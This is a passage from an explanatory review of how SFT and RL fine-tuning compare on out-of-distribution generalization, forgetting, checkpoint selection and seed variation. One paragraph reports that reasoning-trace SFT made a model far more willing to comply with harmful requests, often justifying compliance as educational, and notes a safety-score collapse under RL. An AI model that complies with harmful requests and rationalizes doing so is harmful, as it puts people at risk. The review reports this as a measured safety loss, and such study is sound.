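Ren and colleagues report two different measurements of the original model's science score, 44.1% here and 41.8% in the three-seed table. The choice of training solutions made a far larger difference. With the mixed-quality solutions, OOD scores fell and recovered little or not at all, so someone who used only that dataset could conclude that SFT doesn't generalize.

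The Countdown results also show that SFT on a narrow arithmetic game need not harm other abilities. A model trained on the game improved at science and coding, probably because it learned to try alternatives and check its work. In the original GeneralPoints experiments, models trained on short answers, which contain few examples of either.

The base model matters too. With the same mathematics traces, Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters recovered but gained less than the 14-billion-parameter model, while the 1.7-billion-parameter model had marginal or negative gains on every test. This is consistent with Jin and colleagues' finding that Qwen-2.5-3B's instruction-following score fell during training on Open-R1 data, from 54.2 before SFT to 47.3 at checkpoint 600 and 39.4 at checkpoint 2,400. Size explains only part of the difference, because larger models did not recover fully either.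 Granite-4.1-8B ended well above its original science score but 13 points below its original instruction-following score.

Differences in the training schedule are harder to assess. Ren and colleagues used a learning rate 50 times higher than Jin and colleagues. When Ren and colleagues cut that rate to a fifth, the model followed instructions even worse after one epoch, and a second epoch barely helped. A low learning rate may therefore prolong the dip, but it would not by itself produce the card game's early rise and later decline.

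The kind of distribution shift may matter most. In GeneralPoints, every training example with a king reinforces the rule that a king is worth 10, and the OOD test changes that rule. More SFT can make the model less likely to follow the new rule, even when the prompt states it. Mathematics examples don't contradict what the model needs for science or coding, so more training on them can improve performance in those domains. None of these studies varied answer format, base model, training schedule and kind of shift together, so we can't say how much each contributes.

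### Matching questions, correct answers and total rollouts

SFT and RL can receive different amounts of information even when the number of questions or training steps is equal. Ren and colleagues trained the same base model with SFT and with GRPO, an RL method, using the same mathematics questions and batch size for 640 updates. SFT did better on all five tests of mathematics, science, coding and general reasoning, but results on other abilities were mixed. SFT also had the advantage of training on reasoning from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, while with GRPO the model had to generate its own solutions. The two methods used different amounts of computation, and Ren and colleagues do not claim that SFT is better in general.

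Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, tested what happens as the two methods' data become more similar. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems. RL generated eight rollouts for each question, whereas a typical SFT dataset has only one answer per question. They therefore built SFT datasets to match RL in four ways:

| Quantity matched to RL | Size of the SFT dataset | SFT on general reasoning, compared with RL |
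|---|---|---|
| Questions | About 15,000 answers | Clearly worse |
| Questions RL solved at least once | About 10,000 answers | Worse, but better than with all questions |
| Correct rollouts for each question | About 39,000 answers | Slightly worse |
| All rollouts for each question | About 138,000 answers | About equal |

The last dataset added about 98,000 wrong answers to the 39,000 correct ones. The wrong answers seem to have helped, perhaps because many contain correct intermediate steps. RL makes such answers less likely instead of teaching the model to reproduce them.

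The source of the answers also mattered. Hou and colleagues collected answers from both Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, and the model already trained with RL. With one answer per question, training on the RL model's answers led to better general reasoning than training on Qwen3-14B's, and a mixture with 70% from the RL model did best. With 138,000 answers, SFT on a mixture with 90% from the RL model outperformed RL.

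This shows that the SFT objective can produce a model that generalizes as well as an RL model, but not that SFT can replace RL, because most of the data in the best mixture can only be created by running RL first. SFT then copies answers from a model whose reasoning RL has already improved, so its success may be partly due to RL. The 138,000-answer dataset also requires many more updates than the 15,000-answer one, but Hou and colleagues report a further experiment in which the benefit of more data was not simply due to extra computation.

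The general-reasoning tests add another complication. The following scores come from SFT with one answer per question:

| Test | Original model | RL | SFT, answers from the RL model | SFT, answers from Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACPBench (planning) | 23.3 | 50.1 | 58.0 | 45.3 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 10.9 | 42.9 | 33.8 | 42.1 |
| C-Eval (Chinese exams) | 40.1 | 43.6 | 42.4 | 36.5 |
| GroundCocoa (matching conditions) | 34.7 | 34.8 | 35.6 | 33.2 |
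| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 9.2 | 45.7 | 19.4 | 1.1 |

RL's largest lead is on MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options and guessing would score about 10%. A score of 1.1% suggests that the scoring program often could not find a valid answer. Jin and colleagues list 67.1% on MMLU-Pro for a model they also call Qwen-2.5-7B. Part of RL's apparent gain in reasoning may therefore come from finishing answers in the expected form, which is useful in deployment but different from learning to reason about new subjects.

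### Rare solution methods

Hou and colleagues suggest that larger SFT datasets help because they include more ways of solving a problem. They had another language model label the solution methods in the training answers, and it identified 138, a few very common and many rare. Datasets with more answers per question covered more of the rare methods, and models trained on them used these methods more often on MMLU-Pro and solved more questions with them. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because more answers also bring other kinds of variety.

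Their theory shows how the effect could arise in a very simple Transformer. Each training question has K correct answers, each representing a method, but one method dominates the SFT data. Each OOD question can be solved by only one method. SFT does well on methods that make up at least 1/log K of the training answers. On methods with a share of 1/K or less, the SFT model's probability of answering correctly is at most one half. RL succeeds on all the methods because every correct answer earns the same reward.

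The theory gives RL an advantage that it may lack in practice. The theory uses the expected reward over all possible answers, but real RL can reinforce only the answers the model samples, so it can't reward a rare method the model never tries. Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that RL mainly makes models better at finding answers they could already reach with many attempts.

Jin and colleagues give a related reason why RL can repair damage from SFT. The cards 1, 3, K and 6, with K counting as 10, make 24 as (10 × 3) − (6 ÷ 1) and also as (10 × 3) − (6 × 1). If the training answer uses division, SFT penalizes the model for writing the multiplication version, while RL rewards both. Adding several correct answers to each SFT question would reduce this difference, which fits the improvement Hou and colleagues found when they matched the number of correct rollouts. *Why Does RL Generalize Better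 Than SFT?* (2026) also changes the SFT data, filtering the examples used to train vision-language models to narrow the gap with RL.

### Keeping old abilities and gaining new ones

The case for RL is stronger when it comes to how much a model forgets while learning a new task. Researchers can compare methods fairly by training many models with each, using different settings, and plotting old-task performance against new-task performance, so that the comparison doesn't depend on one arbitrary stopping point. A method's Pareto frontier consists of its models that no other model from that method beats on both. If one method's frontier lies above the other's, that method keeps more old ability at the same level of new-task performance.

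Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal used this approach in *RL's Razor* (2025) and found that RL forgot less than SFT at similar new-task performance. They attribute this to how far fine-tuning moves the model's answers from the base model's. They measure that distance with KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same answers.

A small example shows why RL can stay closer. Suppose the base model solves a problem with formula A 30% of the time and formula B 10% of the time, and is wrong otherwise. A model that always answers correctly but keeps the same balance between the formulas would use A 75% of the time and B 25%. Its KL divergence from the base model is

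0.75 × ln(0.75/0.30) + 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.10) = 0.92

This is the smallest possible divergence for a model that is always correct. If SFT instead teaches the model to use only B, because the example answers use only B, the divergence is ln(1/0.10) = 2.30. Both models have perfect accuracy on the new task, but the second has changed more than necessary. RL tends towards the smaller change because it starts from answers the model already gives.

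A model that forgets less during training has not necessarily learned more. Ren and colleagues point out that many comparisons of SFT and RL test whether models keep existing abilities, often starting from models already trained to follow instructions. They started from models without that training and tested whether SFT added abilities. A test of forgetting would not measure gains such as the rise in science from about 42% to 63%. The losses on Jin and colleagues' public benchmarks, by contrast, involve abilities the models had before SFT.

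A single SFT run can improve a model's reasoning while also making it more likely to comply with harmful requests, as Ren and colleagues found. The increase in compliance was much smaller when they used the same questions and final solutions but left out the reasoning traces. After training with the traces, 67.3% of the 14-billion-parameter model's responses to harmful requests showed signs of justifying compliance, for instance by describing the answer as educational, compared with 31.0% after training without the traces and 6.3% for the original model. These percentages come from a program that counts certain kinds of phrases, which it has more chances to find in longer reasoning. Still, a developer who tested the model only on science and coding would have missed a serious loss of safety.

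Models can lose abilities under RL too, as the collapse in Qwen's safety score after 400 steps shows. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) attribute RL's usual advantage to on-policy data, which are answers the model itself generates during training. This explanation is consistent with Hou and colleagues' finding that answers from a close relative of the base model worked better than those from a stronger but less similar one. It also suggests that developers could reduce forgetting in SFT by periodically having the model generate new answers and training it on the correct ones.

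## How should a fair comparison be run and reported?

Whether one method beats another often depends on what researchers hold equal, as the dispute over SFT and RL shows. They should therefore settle the question before training, and save enough results to see whether another reasonable comparison would give a different answer. A sound procedure has eight steps:

1. State the question: which finished model to deploy, which method gives more OOD accuracy at a given ID accuracy, or which method is better at its own best checkpoint.
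2. Choose what to match, such as ID accuracy or computation, and note what that choice leaves free to vary.
3. Save checkpoints throughout every run.
4. Tune every method, including the baseline, with the same budget.
5. Write down the rule for choosing checkpoints before looking at any OOD test scores.
6. Plot OOD accuracy against ID accuracy for every checkpoint.
7. Compare the methods only at ID accuracies that both of them reached.
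8. Repeat the runs with several random seeds and report all of them.

### An example with two methods

Suppose researchers train a model with method P and another with method Q, and evaluate three checkpoints of each. P's checkpoints have ID and OOD accuracies of 80% and 70%, then 88% and 76%, then 92% and 75%. Q's have 80% and 66%, then 88% and 75%, then 94% and 79%. These invented results allow five comparisons:

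| Where the methods are compared | P, OOD | Q, OOD | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% ID accuracy | 70% | 66% | P by 4 points |
| 88% ID accuracy | 76% | 75% | P by 1 point |
| 92% ID accuracy | 75% | about 77.7% | Q by 2.7 points |
| Last checkpoint | 75% | 79% | Q by 4 points |
| Checkpoint with the highest OOD accuracy | 76% | 79% | Q by 3 points |

The comparisons at 80%, 88% and 92% show which method gives more OOD accuracy for its ID accuracy. P does up to about 89%, where straight lines between the checkpoints cross, and Q does from there to 92%. Q has no checkpoint at 92%, so we estimated its score from a straight line between its last two checkpoints:

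75 + (92 − 88)/(94 − 88) × (79 − 75) = 77.7

Drawing the line on the probit scale gives 77.5%, so the choice of scale hardly matters here. Measuring a saved checkpoint near 92% would be better than relying on either estimate.

Someone choosing between the two finished models should compare the last checkpoints and deploy Q's. That model's 4-point lead doesn't show that Q is more robust at equal ID accuracy, because its ID accuracy is also 2 points higher.

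Comparing the methods at their highest OOD accuracy gives an upper limit on how good each can get. A developer without labelled OOD data would have no reason to prefer P's second checkpoint to its last one, which has higher ID accuracy, so they would choose the last one and get 75%.

A matched comparison is impossible above 92% ID accuracy because P never exceeded that level. P's OOD accuracy fell between its last two checkpoints, but we can't assume it would keep falling. The researchers could train P for longer or compare the two methods' effective robustness.

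Test set size also matters. With 2,000 OOD images, the difference between two accuracies near 75% has a 95% margin of error of about ±2.7 points if the errors are independent, so P's 1-point lead at 88% is no evidence that P is better there, and Q's lead at 92% is borderline. It would be fair to report that P was better at 80% ID accuracy, that the methods were close at 88%, and that Q's final model was the most accurate on both ID and OOD data.

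### Choosing what to match

Each quantity that researchers can hold equal suits a different question:

| Held equal | Question it suits | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| ID accuracy | Which method gives more OOD accuracy for its ID accuracy? | Training time, computation, confidence |
| ID loss | The same question, when accuracy is near 100% | Accuracy, training time, computation |
| Computation | Which method makes better use of a fixed budget? | ID accuracy, number of steps |
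| Training data | Which method learns more from the same examples? | Number of passes, computation, ID accuracy |
| Distance from the starting model | Which method keeps more old ability for the same amount of change? | Performance on the new task, kind of change |

A match on ID accuracy has to be close. Between 80% and 88% ID accuracy, Q gains 1.1 points of OOD accuracy for each point of ID accuracy. If Q's second checkpoint had 89% ID accuracy instead of 88%, that mismatch alone could raise its OOD accuracy by as much as P's lead.

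When both methods have nearly 100% ID accuracy, as the COGS models do, it is almost no use for matching them. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) describes an earlier experiment in which 50 networks learned to replace symbols. All 50 had over 99% ID accuracy, but their accuracy on the most variable OOD test ranged from close to 0% to over 90%. A larger ID test set would not reveal which rule each model has learned, so researchers should also plot OOD accuracy against training steps and check whether it has stopped changing.

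Loss still varies when accuracy has reached its limit. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) uses loss to decide which CIFAR-10 networks to compare. In its main analysis of model selection, each group contains only finished runs of the same architecture with an ID loss of at most 0.01. This excludes undertrained networks but does not match the remaining ones on loss, since losses of 0.01 and 0.0001 both qualify.

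Comparing methods at equal computation suits a developer with a fixed compute budget. If each step of P uses twice as much computation as a step of Q, Q gets twice as many steps, and the two will probably finish at different ID accuracies. The method that does better OOD is the better use of that budget, but its advantage may come from having learned the ID task better. Comparing at equal data can be just as ambiguous, because one method may get several training signals from a question where another gets one, as RL does when it samples several rollouts per question.

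For fine-tuning, researchers can also measure how far a model has moved from its starting point, for instance by KL divergence on the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues found that this divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image experiment and 71% in language models. *Retaining by Doing* found a weaker relation. Across its models, methods and datasets, KL divergence had a correlation of 0.52 with the loss of other abilities, so a linear fit would account for only about 27% of the variation. It estimated the divergence from 100 examples, so noise may have weakened the correlation.

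Matching on distance can also remove the effect under study. If RL causes less forgetting because it changes the model less, RL and SFT may look equally good at equal distance, even though RL's smaller change is a real advantage. Shenfeld and colleagues tested the role of distance more directly in the image experiment. They calculated which correct labels would move the model least, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL. This is better evidence about the cause than a comparison of models that happened to end up at the same distance.

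### Tuning and half-trained models

Using the same settings for every method is unfair. Wen and colleagues found that the optimizer Lion worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6, compared with about 0.1 for AdamW, so any shared value would handicap at least one of them. They also found that the usual baseline was badly tuned. In a widely copied recipe for a 100-million-parameter language model, changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast.

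That is as large as the advantage many papers claim for new optimizers. Against a well-tuned AdamW, no alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast, and at 1.2 billion parameters the speedup was only about 1.1 times. These experiments measured ordinary language-model loss, but an undertuned baseline could exaggerate a gain in OOD accuracy in the same way. Researchers should therefore give the baseline as many tuning runs as the new method, choose settings for both with the same validation data, and report the number of runs.

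Matching models on ID accuracy can also mean comparing a finished model with a half-trained one. At 92% ID accuracy, P's model has finished training, but Q's is only midway through its run. Wen and colleagues warn that learning rate decay can change the ranking in such cases.

To check for this, the researchers could train Q again with a shorter schedule that finishes near 92% ID accuracy. They need to do this only at the ID accuracies that matter most to their conclusion. If the new run matches the mid-run checkpoint, the schedule probably didn't cause the result.

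### Fixing the rule for choosing checkpoints

Researchers can inflate a score by choosing the checkpoint on the OOD test set. Suppose a run's checkpoints are all equally good, and each measured score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, which is about right for 2,000 test images. The best of five scores will then be 1.2 points too high on average, and the best of fifty will be 2.2 points too high. The real inflation is usually smaller because neighbouring checkpoints make similar mistakes.

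*From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* measured the problem in 75 fine-tuning runs of language models, mostly on mathematics. The best and worst checkpoints in a run typically differed by 3.5 points. In the split-half test described earlier, the chosen checkpoint beat the last one by 1.33 points on the questions used to choose it but by only 0.05 points on the other questions, so almost all of the apparent gain was luck.

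Separate validation data removes this inflation but may not identify a better checkpoint. In 60 of the mathematics runs, choosing by accuracy on about 300 validation examples was no better than keeping the last checkpoint (average difference 0.01 points, 95% interval −0.33 to +0.35). Choosing by validation loss was 0.70 points worse than keeping the last checkpoint. The last checkpoint is therefore a useful reference in any comparison, since it requires no selection. It would be a poor choice in adversarial training, though, where robust error rises late in the run.

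The rule for choosing a checkpoint can also change which method wins. In *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, the specialized methods for one type of network averaged 1.03 points below ERM on new datasets when checkpoints were chosen using source validation data, but 2.80 points above ERM when checkpoints from the same runs were chosen using target data. Across all four types of network, choosing with source validation data achieved 53% of the gain available from combining three kinds of technique on new datasets, but only 26% when the phone was in a new position on the body.

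Reporting results under both rules shows how much a method depends on good selection. *HAROOD* (2025), another benchmark for activity recognition, mainly uses source validation but also reports results selected using the target data. Researchers should state which rule produced each number.

### Variation across seeds and checkpoints

McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, for three epochs each, varying only the random seed, which determines the starting values of any new weights and the order of the training examples. ID accuracy was always between 83.6% and 84.8%. Accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on HANS pairs that swap the subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor".

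The 100 models had the same training method, the same number of epochs and nearly the same ID accuracy. Comparing one run of P with one run of Q could therefore show a gap of tens of points even if P and Q were the same method.

We can estimate how many runs such a comparison needs. On the wider group of HANS pairs in which the second sentence rearranges words from the first without following from it, the standard deviation between runs was 12 points. If two methods both vary this much and each has n runs, the 95% margin of error on the difference between their averages is about 1.96 × 12 × √(2/n):

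| Runs per method | Margin of error on the difference |
|---|---|
| 1 | ±33 points |
| 5 | ±15 points |
| 10 | ±11 points |
| 100 | ±3 points |

Training stage may explain some of the variation. Tu and colleagues found that BERT's accuracy on HANS kept rising until around epoch 10, so after three epochs some of the 100 models may have been further along than others. Training them for longer would show whether the slower ones catch up.

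*The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets* (Zhou, Nie and colleagues, 2020) found large variation within runs as well. On a test of numerical reasoning, accuracy could change sharply from one checkpoint to the next while ID accuracy rose smoothly. Across ten seeds, the standard deviation of BERT's final accuracy was 0.24 points on MNLI, 1.51 on HANS and 3.76 on the numerical test.

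If a model's success on each example were independent of its success on the others, the last two figures would be only 0.10 and 0.33. They are much larger because the examples come from templates, so a model that learns to handle one sentence pair usually gets many similar pairs right too. A margin of error based on the number of examples is therefore far too small, as with the Camelyon17 patches from only ten slides.

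Some newer language models don't fluctuate like this. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models from two families on small sets of sentence pairs. OOD accuracy swung widely during training for OPT, released in 2022, but not for the more recent OLMo2. Researchers can check for such swings by plotting OOD accuracy at every checkpoint. If it swings, an average over several neighbouring checkpoints is more reliable than a single one.

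The number of seeds needed also depends on the task. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports the variance of ID accuracy over five seeds on standard language tasks. The corresponding standard deviations range from about 0.3 points on QQP, a large set of question pairs, to 4.3 points on RTE, a much smaller dataset.

Some of this variation comes from the test set and would vanish with more test examples. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 fine-tuning runs each of BERT Base and BERT Large on paraphrase detection. For BERT Base, the standard deviation in test error was 0.80 points, but the estimate for an unlimited test set was only 0.21. For BERT Large, the two figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so its runs did differ in quality. Picking seeds by validation score was almost useless for BERT Base,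 because the top 15% of runs on the validation set were only 0.09 points better than average on the test set. Researchers should report the average and spread over all seeds instead of the best result.

An easy first test is to rerun the baseline with new seeds before comparing it with anything. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) does this for SFT and RL recipes, keeping the data, settings and number of steps the same. The variation between runs of the same recipe was roughly twice the sampling variation that published error bars usually show. The researchers concluded that they had been reporting differences too small for their tests to detect.

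### Out-of-distribution validation sets

Developers who can get labelled data from a shifted setting can use some of it to choose checkpoints and keep the rest for the final test. Wenzel and colleagues found that accuracy on other shifted datasets predicted accuracy on the shift of interest better than any ID measure did, and they call selecting on it the most reliable procedure they tested. Accuracy on artificially corrupted images was a poor substitute because it added little information beyond ID accuracy.

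Zhou and colleagues tried the most favourable version, using 80% of each shifted dataset to choose a BERT checkpoint and the other 20% to test it. Compared with choosing checkpoints on MNLI, this raised average accuracy from 61.6% to 64.3% on HANS and from 41.1% to 48.2% on the numerical test. Variation between seeds did not always shrink, and on another test the standard deviation across seeds rose from 0.88 to 2.70 points. Several runs are therefore still needed, even with an ideal validation set.

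Such a validation set is much less useful when nobody knows in advance what the shift will be. Boglioni and colleagues tested whether success on one shift predicts success on another. They fine-tuned each model on SNLI or MNLI, two collections of sentence pairs, and evaluated its checkpoints on seven other datasets. They calculated a measure much like effective robustness for every checkpoint on each dataset, then measured how it correlated between datasets.

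The correlations followed no general pattern. Two datasets could have a strong positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another. A checkpoint that does unusually well on HANS for its ID accuracy may therefore do unusually badly on a different shift. The best OPT model trained on SNLI scored 86.0% on MNLI but 49.7% on PAWS, the paraphrase test, where guessing would give 50%. The study covers only one kind of task, but its results are a good reason to use several OOD test sets and report each separately.

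A narrow OOD validation set can be worse than none for selecting models. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) tests models on new combinations of familiar attributes. Its OOD validation set contained a single unseen combination, and selecting models by ID accuracy usually worked better. Models selected by ID accuracy still had an average accuracy gap of 9.26% to the best available ones.

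Researchers who want to know how a method will perform under an unknown shift should therefore keep at least one kind of shift out of both tuning and checkpoint selection. For example, if they use one hospital's scans to choose the checkpoint, they should run the final test on scans from a different hospital. Testing on more scans from the first hospital would instead measure how well the method performs when developers already have labelled data from the place where they will use it.

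Unlabelled data may be enough to choose a better stopping point. Guiroy, Pal and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Meta-Learning Generalization with Activation-Based Early-Stopping*, studied networks that learn to recognize new kinds of object from a few examples. They tracked statistics of each layer's outputs, such as the average, on validation images and on a handful of unlabelled images from the new dataset. They stopped training when the two sets of statistics began to move in different directions. On average, this recovered 47.8% of the accuracy lost by stopping on ordinary validation data instead of at the best time, with 69.2% recovered where the loss was large and 14.5% where it was small. The experiments cover only image classification with few examples, so researchers would need to test the rule on their own task before using it to compare methods.
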